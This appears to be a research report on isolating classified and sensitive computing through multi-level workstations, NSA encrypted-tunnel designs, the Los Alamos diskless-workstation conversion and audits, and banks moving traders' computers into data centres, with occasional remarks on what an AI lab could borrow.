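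With everything on one screen, people can easily type into the wrong window. The laboratory addressed this with a keyboard that changes colour to match the classification of the active window. One model also has a small display that shows the classification and the name of the virtual machine. The keyboard is a cheap remedy for a mistake that the isolation software can't catch, because the software can't detect which window the user meant to type in.

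Some add-ons slightly weaken the separation between networks. One third-party email program combined messages, calendars and contacts from several networks in one view by transferring metadata (information about the messages). The contents stayed where they were, but knowing who wrote to whom can itself be sensitive. Users probably want other conveniences too, and each one gives the approving officials another flow of data to examine.

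Wetsig (2022) reports in *AFRL-developed cross-domain access system expands across federal government* that SecureView had more than 16,000 users, double the number in 2017. Some sites had over 30 domains on a single workstation. In 2013, Woodruff had recommended two to three gigabytes of memory per network. At that rate, 30 networks would need 60 to 90 gigabytes, so many of these domains probably did little more than display remote desktops.

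SecureView could work that way from early on. In its "thin" configuration, the PC stores no data and runs no applications except the program that displays a remote desktop. Version 2.0 added a small read-only virtual machine for the same purpose, which keeps nothing between sessions. An agency could therefore use a full virtual machine for imagery and a stateless one for email on the same PC. The table shows how the choice affects the desk.

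| Arrangement | Where programs run | What keeps networks apart | What a thief could find | When the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A PC for each network | On each PC | Separate hardware and cables | Files on every disk, unless encrypted | Local work continues |
| Sun Ray with a trusted server | On servers | Trusted Solaris | No user files | Work stops |
| SecureView with full virtual machines | On the PC | The hypervisor and processor | Virtual machines and their files, unless encrypted | Local work continues |
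| SecureView in thin mode | On servers | The hypervisor and processor | Display software and settings | Work stops |

Keeping networks apart is therefore a separate decision from keeping files off the desk. SecureView keeps networks apart, but with full virtual machines it still stores files at the desk, so its 16,000 users shouldn't all count as users of stateless terminals. Their use of it shows that agencies with very strict security requirements will accept storage at the desk when they have a good enough reason, such as performance, and trust the isolation and encryption.

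### Intel's cost comparison for 10,000 users

The laboratory's 2013 briefing includes a summary, credited to Intel, comparing SecureView's lifetime cost with the alternatives. In that summary, SecureView would cost up to 67% less than an architecture with a separate system for each domain, and 45% less than thin clients that could reach several domains.

Intel's analysis covered deployment and support for 10,000 users. It included client, server and network hardware over a full upgrade cycle, along with power, preparation, deployment and management. It also included the work analysts lose when server-hosted desktops leave them waiting for slow systems or busy networks. Including lost work is legitimate because analysts' time is expensive, but the estimate can determine the result. Assuming that each analyst loses ten minutes a day gives a very different total from assuming one minute, and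 the briefing doesn't give Intel's figure.

Intel also had an interest in the answer. It had been a partner in the SecureView project since 2010, and SecureView requires a PC with Intel's vPro technology, whereas a Sun Ray contained no Intel processor.

Intel had a reason to prefer PCs, but its two percentages still imply that thin clients cost around 40% less than separate PCs for each network. If the separate PCs cost $100 in total and SecureView saves 67%, SecureView costs $33. If that is 45% less than the thin clients, the thin clients cost about $60. The calculation is rough, because "up to 67%" may describe the most favourable case, but it suggests that most of the saving comes from giving up the extra computers, whatever replaces them.

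The briefing's prices for individual components are easier to check. A suitable desktop cost $795 before options. A XenClient XT licence listed at $610, but government customers could buy one through the laboratory for $249, including the first year's maintenance. The basic hardware and software therefore cost $1,044. Support could cost as little as $25 per seat for large orders, and installation and encrypted network connections were extra. The Route Fifty reviewer, who was given a similar licence price, had seen secure KVM switches that cost more.

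One of SecureView's advantages in this comparison was that it did not need a large group of servers to run people's desktops. An organisation that uses it in thin mode has to buy those servers anyway and loses much of the advantage over thin clients. This matters for the version the Air Force later adopted for working from home.

### SIPRNet at home

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, many people with access to classified networks could not go to the buildings that housed them. The Air Force Research Laboratory adapted SecureView for these people as part of the Advanced Battle Management System, a command-and-control modernisation programme. The laboratory's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) DeviceOne SecureView* quotes Preston Dunlap, then the Air Force's chief architect, calling the team's work "heroic".

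*SecureView* (Air Force Research Laboratory, 2022) describes a home system with three parts: a SecureView laptop that can handle several classification levels, encrypted tunnels over commercial internet connections, and a virtual desktop in the SIPRNet data centre that provides the user's applications and storage. The laptop is a full PC, but the Secret documents stay in the data centre. The laboratory built SecureView to give analysts local computing power, but by this stage was using it much like a terminal, probably because a laptop in a home is easier to steal than a PC in a guarded building.

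The tunnels follow the rules of Commercial Solutions for Classified, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme. The programme lets government organisations protect classified information with combinations of commercial products instead of encryption equipment made specially for the government. The NSA publishes designs called capability packages, which describe how to combine the products without requiring a particular brand. NSA's *Capability Packages* describes the central idea for connections between sites as "two nested, independent encryption tunnels".

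In the mobile version, the user's device encrypts the data for the inner tunnel, encrypts it again for the outer one, and sends it over the internet. At the edge of the organisation's network, one piece of equipment removes the outer layer and sends the still-encrypted data across an intermediate "gray" network. A second piece of equipment then removes the inner layer, and the data enters the classified network. An attacker who finds a flaw in the outer product gets only data that the inner layer still encrypts. The layers must be independent, because two products with the same flaw would protect the data little better than one.

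The number of layers also depends on which network carries the traffic. According to the laboratory's 2013 briefing, one tunnel was enough to carry SIPRNet traffic over JWICS, because JWICS has the higher classification. JWICS traffic needed two layers to travel over SIPRNet or the internet.

A laptop used away from the office must also protect any data it holds, and one way to do this is to store the data elsewhere. The NSA was working on this for smartphones by 2012, when its *Mobility Capability Pkg Vers 2 0* included a web-based "non-resident data" capability, which let users work with information on the phone without storing it there. The SIPRNet virtual desktop applies a similar idea to a laptop.

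The other method is to store the data under strong encryption. MAG Aerospace's *Mobility Access Case Study* (2021) describes a military command whose laptops and tablets had storage encryption registered with the NSA. The command could treat the devices as unclassified when they were powered off, so people could take them off the campus. This weakens the argument that only an empty device is safe to lose. But the unclassified treatment applies only when the device is off, and a laptop that has just been closed may still have keys and documents in memory.

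SecureView uses both methods. Its 2022 version supports self-encrypting drives, which encrypt everything written to them and can require a smart card or password to unlock. The laboratory preferred these drives to running separate encryption in each virtual machine, partly to save money. Encryption is useful even if every document stays in the data centre, because the laptop still stores its virtual machines, settings and tunnel credentials.

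Zero clients and encryption don't control who can see the screen. At the office, guards and locked doors keep people without clearance away from it, but at home a visitor could read a Secret document over the user's shoulder.

The system may also be hard to manage. CACI's *Archon Client* (2025) calls most mobile devices that comply with the NSA's rules "costly, complicated, and difficult to deploy and manage at scale", though CACI is promoting its own preconfigured laptop and so has reason to exaggerate. Still, two tunnels mean two sets of software, certificates and updates, which an organisation with several thousand laptops would probably struggle to maintain. The difficulty hasn't deterred everybody. Wetsig quotes SecureView's deputy manager as saying that remote access had become more of a focus for users since the pandemic.

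### Who approves the connection

An agency needs approval before it can use one of these systems. The government keeps a list, called the baseline, of cross-domain products that have passed its central review, and officials responsible for the networks then decide whether a particular system may operate. This can involve many decisions. SecureView 1.0 received an authority to operate in August 2011, but version 1.2 needed its own approvals, which came from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in December 2012, the Defense Intelligence Agency in April 2013 and the Air Force in June 2013. Version 1.2 joined the baseline in April 2013, and by September 2013 version 2.0 was being tested.

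Links between Top Secret networks and lower ones need a different kind of approval from links at Secret and below, such as having SIPRNet and the unclassified NIPRNet on the same PC. SecureView 2.0 completed two rounds of testing for the Top Secret approval in the same month that its testing for the Secret-and-below approval began. The U.S. Army's 2024 policy covers only links at Secret and below, which go through the Defense Department's connection approval process under the supervision of the Army's cybersecurity directorate. The policy does not apply to JWICS or to special access programmes, which have additional restrictions on who may know about them.

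Everfox says that Trusted Thin Client is on the current baseline, which the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office now maintains. The company also says the product exceeds the requirements of "Raise the Bar", the government's effort to strengthen these products. A buyer would still need approval for the network it wanted to connect.

Slow approvals give organisations another reason to centralise. Sung Ju In puts the preparation for a Defense Department network approval at six months to a year, with recertification every three to five years. By the project's estimate, a single Army division would need 21 approvals with conventional networks but only five with thin clients, because officials would have fewer separate systems to examine. This reduction would matter less to a private company, which can approve its own network quickly, though it would then lose the benefit of an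 outside examiner.

The NSA documents for work outside the building date from March 2026. Version 2.8.0 of the Mobile Access package adds encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers, but as "objective" requirements, which are goals and not yet the minimum. Version 5.1.0 of the Data at Rest package allows a new design with two layers of software encryption on the same disk, and explains how to use virtual machines on devices with encrypted storage. A separate annex sets rules for continuous monitoring, which now extend to virtual devices. Organisations must register each solution with the NSA and can request a workbook for checking that it complies.

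The NSA still prefers separate hardware in some places, two decades after the Defense Intelligence Agency began removing computers from its analysts' desks. The NSA's March 2026 package for classified Wi-Fi states a preference for separate wireless access systems when an organisation serves several classification levels. The agency has also drafted guidance for user devices that rely on hardware separation.

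Anyone can download the main packages, so an AI lab could use them to copy the two tunnels or the storage rules. Each package also has a classified risk assessment that describes how well the design meets its security requirements. The NSA directs its government customers to JWICS or SIPRNet to read these assessments.

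## Diskless computers at the US nuclear weapons laboratories

Scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories write simulation code and run it on supercomputers, so their work is closer to AI research than that of intelligence analysts, who mostly read and write reports. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, scientists use a classified network to simulate how nuclear weapons would perform and to analyse experiments. About 3,800 people used that network in 2009, according to *Information Security* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

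In 2004 the Energy Department, which oversees the laboratories, proposed removing the disks from their classified desktop computers. Los Alamos left a fairly detailed record because it had a series of well-publicised security failures and had to explain its progress to Congress. Its experience may not be typical of Livermore and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories.

### Missing disks

GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) lists the main security failures. In 1999, a scientist copied classified information onto unmarked disks and took them out of the authorised work areas. In 2000, the laboratory temporarily lost two hard drives of weapon design information that belonged to a nuclear emergency team. Several times in 2003 and 2004, it couldn't account for other removable media.

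Only the 1999 case clearly involved deliberate copying. The others may have been failures of record-keeping, which would be understandable given that the laboratory at one point had 87,000 pieces of classified removable media to track.

A plan to eliminate removable media across the whole weapons complex already existed in August 2000, according to *Letter from POGO to DOE Secretary Bodman regarding unnecessary ongoing cybersecurity weaknesses*, which the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) wrote after a later breach. The plan was to take less than six months and cost $10 million to $15 million. POGO says that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the laboratories, killed it. Nextgov's *Taming the wild west* (2004) mentions a similar proposal from about that time that nobody carried out.

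Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham revived the idea on May 7, 2004, in a speech to security officers titled *Security Police Officer Training Competition* (Abraham, 2004). He proposed moving all classified desktop computing to diskless workstations within five years. He also told the department's chief information officer to work with the NNSA on faster diskless technology, so that scientists could design weapons on it. That suggests he did not think existing products were good enough for the work. Any remaining disks would stay in central locations under a two-man rule, which requires two people to be present whenever anyone handles them.

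Abraham said that no insider would then be able to carry classified data off the site on electronic media, though this promise did not cover paper. He also expected fewer accidents and simpler inventories.

Two months later, after an inventory on July 7, Los Alamos reported two Zip disks of classified material missing. The Department of Energy (2004) announced that Abraham had asked his deputy to look into speeding up the diskless initiative. On July 16 the laboratory's director suspended all but critical work, citing safety as well as security, because a laser had partially blinded a student around the same time. A week later the department halted work with classified removable media at all its sites. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004) describes the aim as a complete inventory, with specific people responsible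 for each item. The inventories turned up at least one more problem. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Inventory Reveals Accounting Discrepancy For Classified Media In Albuquerque Office* (2004) reports a discrepancy over three electronic copies of one document at the agency's own offices.

Most sites were working normally within six weeks, but parts of Los Alamos took up to ten months. The laboratory estimated the cost of its shutdown at $121 million, and the NNSA's upper estimate was $370 million. *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, a report by the department's Inspector General (Friedman), takes both figures from an earlier GAO review. Neither is reliable, because the laboratory did not record the time its staff spent on the shutdown.

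### The 2006 breach

The diskless initiative moved slowly at first. D'Agostino (2007), in *Testimony on "Security at Los Alamos National Laboratory"*, told Congress that the department drew up its strategic plan and deployment schedule in 2005. In autumn 2006, many classified computers at Los Alamos could still write to a memory stick.

On October 17, 2006, local police answered a call at the home of a woman who had worked for one of the laboratory's subcontractors. During a drug-related search, they found a flash drive with images of classified documents, along with more than 200 classified documents on paper. Those are the official figures, but the Project On Government Oversight reports three memory sticks.

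The material came from a project to scan classified documents into a searchable archive. The subcontractor's employee did most of the scanning in a vault-type room, which has alarms and access controls. The room also held a library of removable media, several rack-mounted classified computers, and a fast printer on the classified network.

Friedman found that nobody had disabled or secured the ports on those rack-mounted computers, so the employee could have plugged a flash drive into one. Many of the laboratory's roughly 2,700 other classified work areas also had open ports. Seven years earlier, the then Energy Secretary had ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified information onto unclassified devices. The order never became part of the department's general security policy, and Los Alamos carried it out unevenly. Some offices covered their ports with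 tamper-evident tape, and some disabled them in software.

People at the laboratory knew about the gap while the scanning was still going on. In March and April 2006, members of a "diskless computer discussion group" complained by email that they had no common way to control the ports. One pointed out that it would be easy to plug in a recording device and write to it. They copied the messages to the NNSA's local office, but the laboratory never adopted a general solution.

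Locks on the racks would probably have prevented the copying. The laboratory had bought locking racks after an earlier incident, to protect removable media. Managers later decided that racks inside vaults could stay unlocked if the computers in them contained no removable media. They did not account for someone bringing in a blank flash drive and copying data onto it. Workers routinely went into the racks to reset machines, so a colleague standing beside a rack would not have looked suspicious.

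The paper documents probably came from the printer. The employee's job was to scan and index documents, which did not require printing, but the security officer routinely gave every user printer access, and forensic analysis confirmed that the employee had it. Many of the pages the police found were printed on both sides, which the printer could do. The room was so noisy that co-workers said they wouldn't have heard it running.

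Diskless desktops alone probably wouldn't have stopped her. The open ports were on computers in a guarded central room, which is where a diskless system keeps its data, and terminals don't stop people from printing. Port controls, locked racks and narrower printing rights would have done more, and Los Alamos could have had all three without replacing any desktops.

Supervision was weak as well. The Inspector General told Congress that one person often served as both system administrator and security officer, and so approved their own actions (Friedman 2007, *Statement of Gregory H. Friedman*). In a survey that about 80% of the laboratory's organisations had answered so far, 62% of the people identified could have been in that position. The NNSA's local office had the equivalent of one and a half staff to review classified systems and didn't inspect them physically. A more detailed federal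 inspection, normally due every two years, had not happened for about four years, partly because of the 2004 shutdown.

Friedman seems to have been most troubled that the police had found the breach by accident. Without the drug case, the laboratory might never have learned of the theft, so he recommended activity logs, monitoring software and unannounced checks.

### Converting the desktops

In July 2007 the Energy Secretary issued a compliance order requiring 14 corrective actions, and the department fined the laboratory's new operator $300,000. Michael Anastasio, the laboratory's director since June 2006, had reported in April that only the nuclear emergency teams' computers still had open ports (Anastasio 2007, *Responses to Questions from the Honorable Ed Whitfield*).

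Replacing the disks took longer. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Diskless Conversion Project helping Lab manage information security risk* (2008) gives a federal deadline of September 30, 2008 for diskless classified computing. It calls the change a significant departure from the laboratory's practices in early 2006, so most of the work probably happened in the two and a half years before the deadline.

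A diskless workstation needs a network connection, and the classified network originally served only a small part of the roughly 40-square-mile site. The laboratory extended it to another third of the people who did classified work. It also built a "Super" vault-type room, which opened in September 2007, to hold central servers and a library of removable media under the care of trained security staff. The room was to replace at least six others, and the laboratory planned four more Super rooms by early 2010.

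The laboratory had converted 94% of its targeted workstations by September 25, 2008, five days before the deadline, according to *Testimony of Dr. Michael R. Anastasio* (Anastasio, 2008). That was a little over four years after Abraham's speech and within his five-year limit. The percentage excludes any computers that were never targeted, and Anastasio didn't give the number of machines it was based on.

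The laboratory also cut its accountable removable media from nearly 12,000 items in June 2006 to about 3,900 in August 2008. Staff destroyed some of it and moved the contents of much of the rest to the network.

GAO puts the cost of expanding the classified network at $48 million in 2009 dollars, including the diskless equipment, and Congress provided $40 million towards it. That is about $12,600 for each of the 3,800 users, but much of the money must have paid for cabling and other infrastructure, and GAO gives no separate figure for the workstations. Charlotte Lindsey, who ran the conversion project, said the project initially had no additional funding. The $48 million is at least three times the amount allowed in the 2000 plan for the entire weapons complex. It is also less than half of the laboratory's estimate of the cost of the 2004 shutdown, so avoiding one more shutdown of that size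 would have paid for the expansion.

### Working without a disk

The new arrangement determined much of a scientist's working day, although Anastasio did not describe one to Congress. To change a simulation program, a scientist would have opened the source code from a central server and saved it back there, because the workstation could not store it. The scientist would then have sent the job over the classified network to a supercomputer. The results would have gone into central storage, where the scientist could have viewed them from the desk.

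None of this needs a local disk, and a supercomputer's output may be too large for one. Scientists would have noticed the change more when they wanted a copy, because they could no longer write a disc in their own offices. They had to use a controlled location or check media out of a staffed library. The laboratory was also moving classified printing into fewer places.

It is less clear whether the editor and the graphics programs ran on the workstation or on a server. Some diskless machines do their own computing, and Anastasio said in his public testimony only that the laboratory was moving to "centrally managed diskless computing". The department was open to such machines. In 2004, SpaceDaily reported a pilot at the department's Oak Ridge site of VenturCom software that let PCs run without disks. VenturCom said the software met NNSA security guidelines. If the laboratory used diskless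 PCs, its scientists kept their local processing power for graphics, and the project is weaker evidence that they could have managed with zero clients.

### Computers that kept their disks

Some classified work could not depend on a network. In April 2007, 259 of the 2,912 classified computers at Los Alamos were not connected to one: 198 desktops, 54 laptops and seven custom experimental devices. Scientists took laptops to experiments in remote parts of the site, and emergency teams needed computers that would work wherever the teams were sent. Some desktops were in buildings without a classified connection, and others stayed off the network because of rules about protecting particular information.

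The laboratory treated an offline laptop much like a large removable disk. When nobody was using it, it went back to a classified media library, and staff had to account for it.

As the 2008 deadline approached, the laboratory also reviewed requests for exemptions. Reviewers asked whether they could eliminate the workstation, whether its user could do the work elsewhere, whether the need justified the expense, and whether the exemption had to be permanent. Anastasio later told Congress that technological limitations had forced a few exceptions, which received extra physical protection and stricter accounting. He did not name the programs or experiments involved.

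### What the auditors found afterwards

Anastasio reported that unauthorised disclosures of classified information had fallen by roughly half in two years. The diskless workstations may have contributed, but the laboratory had also locked its server cabinets, separated its administrators' duties and increased random searches from about ten a day to more than 200.

GAO was less satisfied when it examined five important systems on the classified network between November 2008 and July 2009. It found that users still had more access than their jobs required, the laboratory did not always manage passwords securely, and its logs missed some events. Only one of the five systems had a complete and recently tested plan for recovering from an outage, and such plans matter more once people have no local copies to fall back on.

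The most telling finding was that the laboratory did not mark the classification of individual files on the network or keep an inventory of them, so it didn't know how many classified documents it had there, or of what types. In 2004 it had been unable to find two disks. Five years later it had far fewer disks, but it still didn't know exactly which documents it held or whether authorised people were misusing them. GAO warned that a knowledgeable insider could exploit the weaknesses.

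Part of the trouble was that each division ran its own computers, and the central security group had no authority to enforce the rules. Research organisations often work this way because different projects need different equipment. Los Alamos centralised its storage before it had centralised control over security. GAO doubted that the laboratory would sustain its improvements without more consistent management and oversight.

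The project shows that a large laboratory doing computational research could convert nearly all the workstations it had chosen and continue its mission. It doesn't show how much time or convenience the scientists lost. GAO set out to examine security and spending, and Anastasio's testimony to Congress didn't cover the speed of simulation work after the conversion or what the scientists thought of their new machines.

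## Trading floors: moving the traders' computers to the data centre

Los Alamos took the disks out of its scientists' computers so that people couldn't carry files away. Banks more often moved a trader's whole computer, including the disk, to a locked room elsewhere. Traders are impatient and use a lot of equipment, so trading floors are a good test of how well people can work when their computers are far away.

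### What a trader's desk needs

A trader may watch prices, charts, news and live television at once. Traders usually have four to six 4K screens, according to *Beyond the Workstation* (2026), a white paper from Nutanix, which sells virtual desktop software. Four 4K screens have about 33 million pixels, and sending every pixel in full colour 60 times a second would take almost 48 gigabits per second, far more than an ordinary office connection can carry. A remote display protocol therefore has to compress the picture and send mainly the parts that change, though a lot changes on a trading screen.

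Many traders also use the Bloomberg Terminal, a service for market data, news and trading that costs roughly $32,000 per person per year, according to Nutanix's *The Modern Trader Desktop*. Its keyboard has extra keys and costs around $300. Some desks have biometric readers too. These devices have to work through the terminal on the trader's desk, so an administrator who blocks unfamiliar USB devices must permit them.

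Traders traditionally use a turret, a heavy-duty phone console with many lines. In late 2019 the Swiss bank UBS asked 20 traders to try a software version, and after a month all 20 wanted to keep it for another month, according to *Moonshots shelved*. Some sales traders missed the physical buttons.

Traders need their computers to respond quickly and consistently. Nutanix uses "jitter" to mean mouse lag, late keystrokes and brief freezes, and warns that these can cause mistakes in placing trades. If a trading screen freezes for half a second, the price may have moved by the time the click registers.

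### Three designs

The simplest design is keyboard-and-video extension. Each trader's PC is an ordinary one kept in an equipment room, and an extender links it to the desk. The programs run as before because only the PC's location has changed.

Raritan's *How a trading floor continues its operations during COVID-19 lockdown* describes a version of this at an unnamed major bank that used Raritan's equipment. Each desk had two displays, a Bloomberg keyboard and a box that could connect to several machines over the network. Traders could reach their own PCs from any desk. They also shared Bloomberg terminals, so the bank had to buy fewer.

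A remote workstation also gives each trader a whole computer, but the computer can be in another city because a remote display protocol compresses the picture. Banks often bought PC blades, PCs small enough to stack in racks. The German bank WestLB used them for its Tokyo trading floor in 2004. Each was about the size of a videocassette and had its own processor, memory and hard disk, according to Network Computing's *PC Blades Help Bank Take The Heat* (2004).

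Early blades had to be fairly close to the traders' desks. WatersTechnology's *Carnegie Bank Upgrades PC Blades* reports that the limit at Carnegie Bank was 300 metres until the bank upgraded to a model that used PCoIP.

A shared virtual desktop gives each trader only part of a server. Traders may also share a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that draws their screens and can help compress them.

| Design | What each user has in the data centre | Who it suits | Main drawback |
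|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard-and-video extension | An ordinary PC | Traders with an unusual PC set-up, or who switch between several machines | Every user still needs a PC |
| Remote workstation | A blade or other dedicated PC | Traders with many screens and heavy programs, and people who write code | Spare power on one machine doesn't help anyone else |
| Shared virtual desktop | Part of a server | Office staff, and traders if the server has enough graphics power | One busy user can slow down the others |

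A bank can use different designs for different staff. ClearCube's *Centralized Workstation for Trading Floor* recommends using one connection broker to connect traders to their own machines and administrative staff to shared servers.

### Why early shared desktops fell short

Excel was part of the trouble. Philip, in *Enabling bare metal VDI for the trading floor with HPE Moonshot*, points out that traders use a lot of in-house programs built on Excel, and that most of these are single-threaded, which means they do one calculation at a time and can use only one processor core. A server with dozens of moderately fast cores can serve many office workers, but it may run a trader's spreadsheet more slowly than a good desktop PC. Philip worked for the server company HPE and was selling an alternative with a dedicated blade for each user.

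The screens were another problem, because without a GPU, a server's main processors had to draw and compress the pictures as well as run everyone's programs. NVIDIA's *Hybrid Work Solutions for Financial Services* describes a multinational financial company in the northeastern United States that had 300 traders on thin clients, each with several monitors. The company had performance problems until it added GPUs to the traders' virtual desktops. A New York hedge fund also could not get the speed or screen resolution it needed from virtual desktops until it had GPUs, and only then moved more than 50 traders to them.

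NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, reports lower delay at the first company but gives no measurements. ClearCube sells a separate computer for each trader and argues that sharing a GPU causes unpredictable slowdowns. Both vendors have a commercial interest in their claims, but they agree that a shared server without graphics hardware was a poor choice for traders.

Ignis Asset Management, a British investment firm managing about £67.6 billion, already used virtual desktops, but staff reached them through HP thin clients that ran their own copy of Windows. Staff therefore had two desktops, one local and one remote, which confused them and gave the support team twice as much to look after. Special equipment was also hard to connect.

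Ignis tested several makes and replaced its thin clients with about 200 PCoIP zero clients. The time from switching on to reaching the desktop fell from two and a half minutes to under one, according to 10ZiG's *Ignis Asset Management achieves halved log-in times and improved VDI performance*. If all 200 people started up once a day, together they would wait about five hours less each day. 10ZiG made the terminals and has an interest in praising them, but the explanation is plausible: a zero client has no Windows of its own to start or maintain. Ignis wanted speed and easier support, and 10ZiG doesn't list data protection among Ignis's reasons.

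### Heat, noise and moving desks

Heat was probably the most common reason for moving traders' computers. *Cool Air Commodity*, an article in Engineered Systems about cooling trading floors from below, uses a figure of 1,200 watts per workstation. At that rate, 500 desks give off 600 kilowatts, about as much as 300 domestic fan heaters.

Credit Suisse had this problem when it built a trading floor in Zurich in the early 2000s. The floor had just under 500 desks for trading, asset management and private banking staff, and another 250 for support staff. Swiss energy rules made it more sensible to put most of the traders' PCs in air-conditioned rooms elsewhere than to air-condition the floor. The bank had room for five PCs per trader in the systems room and two under each desk, but its traders had none on the floor. Peter Wiedemeier, the IT vice president, meant to keep it that way and said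 the traders "haven't minded so far", according to WatersTechnology's *CSG's New Zurich Floor Enables Cross-Selling*. The administrative and research staff kept their PCs under their desks, which suggests that secrecy was not the main concern.

A stockbroking firm found that blades cost slightly more than ordinary PCs but saved it from having to upgrade the power and cooling in its new office. John Bryant, who ran its IT, told Information Age that visitors were "staggered" by the silence. Apart from the phones, the trading floor made no noise. The staff noticed little else, except that they couldn't find the button to switch the PC on. (They had to press a key.)

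Moving the computers also moves their heat to the data centre. Consultants from PTS Consulting said in FMLink's *Trends of trading floors* that ordinary data-centre cooling could not cope with a full cabinet of blades. Some firms installed only two of the four racks of blades that would fit, and others paid for extra cooling. HP claims in *Embrace flexible remote access that’s fully data security compliant* that zero clients cut trading-floor cooling costs by as much as half in some deployments, but that leaves out the cost of cooling the computers in the data centre.

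Traders also change desks often. If the computer is in a data centre, the trader can log in at another desk without anyone moving equipment. Sushil Vyas of the American bank Wachovia said in WatersTechnology's *Wachovia Draws More Blades* that the notice for a move was sometimes six weeks and sometimes "six minutes". Wachovia, which said it had the largest blade installation in the world, kept its blades in cooled closets beside the traders. WatersTechnology's *Lloyds TSB Sharpens PC Blades* reports that Lloyds TSB moved 278 people onto a new London floor with HP blades over one bank holiday weekend.

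Disasters were another reason to move the computers. Credit Suisse split its trading room's PCs evenly between two towers of its building, each with its own power supply, so that a failure in one would leave half the machines running. Bryant's firm kept a spare blade running with the main programs already installed. If a trader's blade failed, IT staff could use a web browser to switch the trader to the spare with only a brief interruption. After losing its trading floor in the World Trade Center, the brokerage Icap replaced it with one in Jersey City and locked the traders' PCs in a server room there, according to WatersTechnology's *Icap Capitalizes on Back-Racking*.

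Some firms did care about protecting data. Commerzbank listed security, performance and easier maintenance among its reasons for moving the computers off an early 50-desk floor in Singapore (WatersTechnology, *New 50-Position Floor In Singapore, Commerzbank Centralizes CPUs*). Bryant's firm left out the CD and floppy drives that its old PCs had, and used a Windows setting to block USB memory sticks. Staff could still email data out, but the firm kept a full record of their emails. These are sensible precautions against copying by staff, but the firm could have taken all of them with PCs under the desks.

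The PTS consultants, whose interview seems to date from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, thought that firms had not yet removed PCs from trading floors on a large scale. Many had instead put more PCs under the desks and tried to cool them. Most investment houses were cautious about their trading floors and tried new technology in the back office first.

### How much delay distance adds

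Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. A keystroke has to reach the data centre and the new picture has to come back, so the signal covers the distance twice:

Delay from distance (in milliseconds) = 2 × distance (in km) ÷ 200 = distance ÷ 100

A data centre 50 km away therefore adds 0.5 milliseconds. Cables rarely run straight, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. Cisco gives 0.3 to 0.8 milliseconds as the typical delay of a network on a single campus, so 50 km of fibre adds about as much delay as the network equipment in the office.

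The rest of the delay is much larger. The host has to run the program, draw the picture and encode it, and the terminal has to decode it and wait for the monitor to refresh. NVIDIA measured the whole process, from mouse click to visible result, in a test it called "click to photon". With a GPU doing the encoding, the total was just under 150 milliseconds in 2016, according to Kascade's *NVIDIA GRID Days*. Some of that delay would also occur on a local PC, which also has to run the program and refresh the monitor.

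Adding 50 km to a 150-millisecond response makes it 150.5 milliseconds, an increase of a third of one per cent. Newer equipment may well be faster, but even if the rest of the response took only 30 milliseconds, the distance would add less than 2%. A bank that wants its terminals to feel quicker should therefore spend on graphics and encoding before it considers a nearer building.

Traders may notice the delay over longer distances. When Carnegie Bank adopted PCoIP, an enthusiastic Printz told WatersTechnology that a trader in Charlotte or London wouldn't notice if the PC were in New York. The roughly 850 km between New York and Charlotte adds 8.5 milliseconds of delay, which few people would notice. London is about 5,600 km from New York, which adds at least 56 milliseconds, and a trader might well feel that when dragging a window or typing quickly.

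Moving the traders' computers to the data centre does not slow automated trading. An automated system receives prices, selects trades and sends orders from a computer in the firm's data centre or, better, in the exchange's own building, without using the trader's screen. If a trader changes the program's limits from the terminal, the change may arrive half a millisecond later than from a local PC, but the program still reacts to each new price at its usual speed.

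ClearCube's warning that a millisecond can cost millions is misleading in an advertisement for traders' workstations. It may be true of automated systems, but a person takes around 200 milliseconds to react to a change on the screen. The terminal may not even add its full delay to orders placed by hand, because if the data centre lies between the trader and the exchange, the order would have had to travel the distance from the trader to the data centre anyway.

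The source of a firm's market data can affect delay far more than distance does. Cisco's guide from about 2007 estimates that taking prices directly from an exchange, instead of through a company that collects and repackages them, saved 150 to 500 milliseconds. That is at least 300 times the delay from 50 km of fibre.

### When the traders went home

In March 2020 the pandemic emptied the trading floors just as markets became unusually busy, which was a problem for firms whose traders depended on a PC under the desk. The technology chief of a large bank told Philip that its expensive floors in London and New York now resembled data centres, with PCs but no people, where "a cleaner can accidently knock out a connection".

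One evening, several office PCs lost power at Tradition, a broker between banks. The IT staff suspected a network failure until they found that cleaners had knocked out a power supply. Tradition had shipped equipment to about 600 employees in March and April. In WatersTechnology's *The Problem with Big Ideas*, its chief information officer, Yann L'Huillier, said the company did the equivalent of two and a half years' work in a month. Tradition then considered moving everybody to virtual desktops.

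UBS had made that move about four years earlier. Most banks instead gave staff laptops with the necessary programs installed and connected them to the office through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection. *Libor switch, US capital problems and operating in lockdown* (2020), a commentary from the trade publication Risk.net, judged that virtual desktops left UBS better prepared than most for prolonged remote working. UBS found virtual desktops harder to set up than a VPN but easier to update.

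InvestmentNews' *One-third of UBS staff could work from home permanently* (2020) reports that 80% of the bank's nearly 70,000 employees, or about 56,000 people, were at home at the peak. UBS counted as many as 60,000 people logged on remotely at once. That figure is possibly higher because contractors used the system too. Trading volumes in some areas were 300% higher at the time.

Other banks struggled more that month. Bank of America resorted to transferring positions by hand, and JP Morgan began to run out of time to process each day's trades. Risk.net attributes these problems to known bottlenecks, poor communication and staff shortages, so it would be wrong to blame the lack of virtual desktops. UBS's experience is good evidence for keeping the desktop in a data centre but much weaker evidence for zero clients, because its employees connected from laptops, and malware on a laptop can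 record whatever the remote desktop shows.

Raritan's customer, a bank, came closer to using true terminals at home. It sent its traders the same small boxes they had used on the trading floor, along with a preconfigured hardware VPN device. The traders plugged them in and connected to their usual machines. The IT department monitored the access logs and blocked access to some servers outside set hours. Raritan doesn't say how many traders took part, so this shows only that the arrangement is possible.

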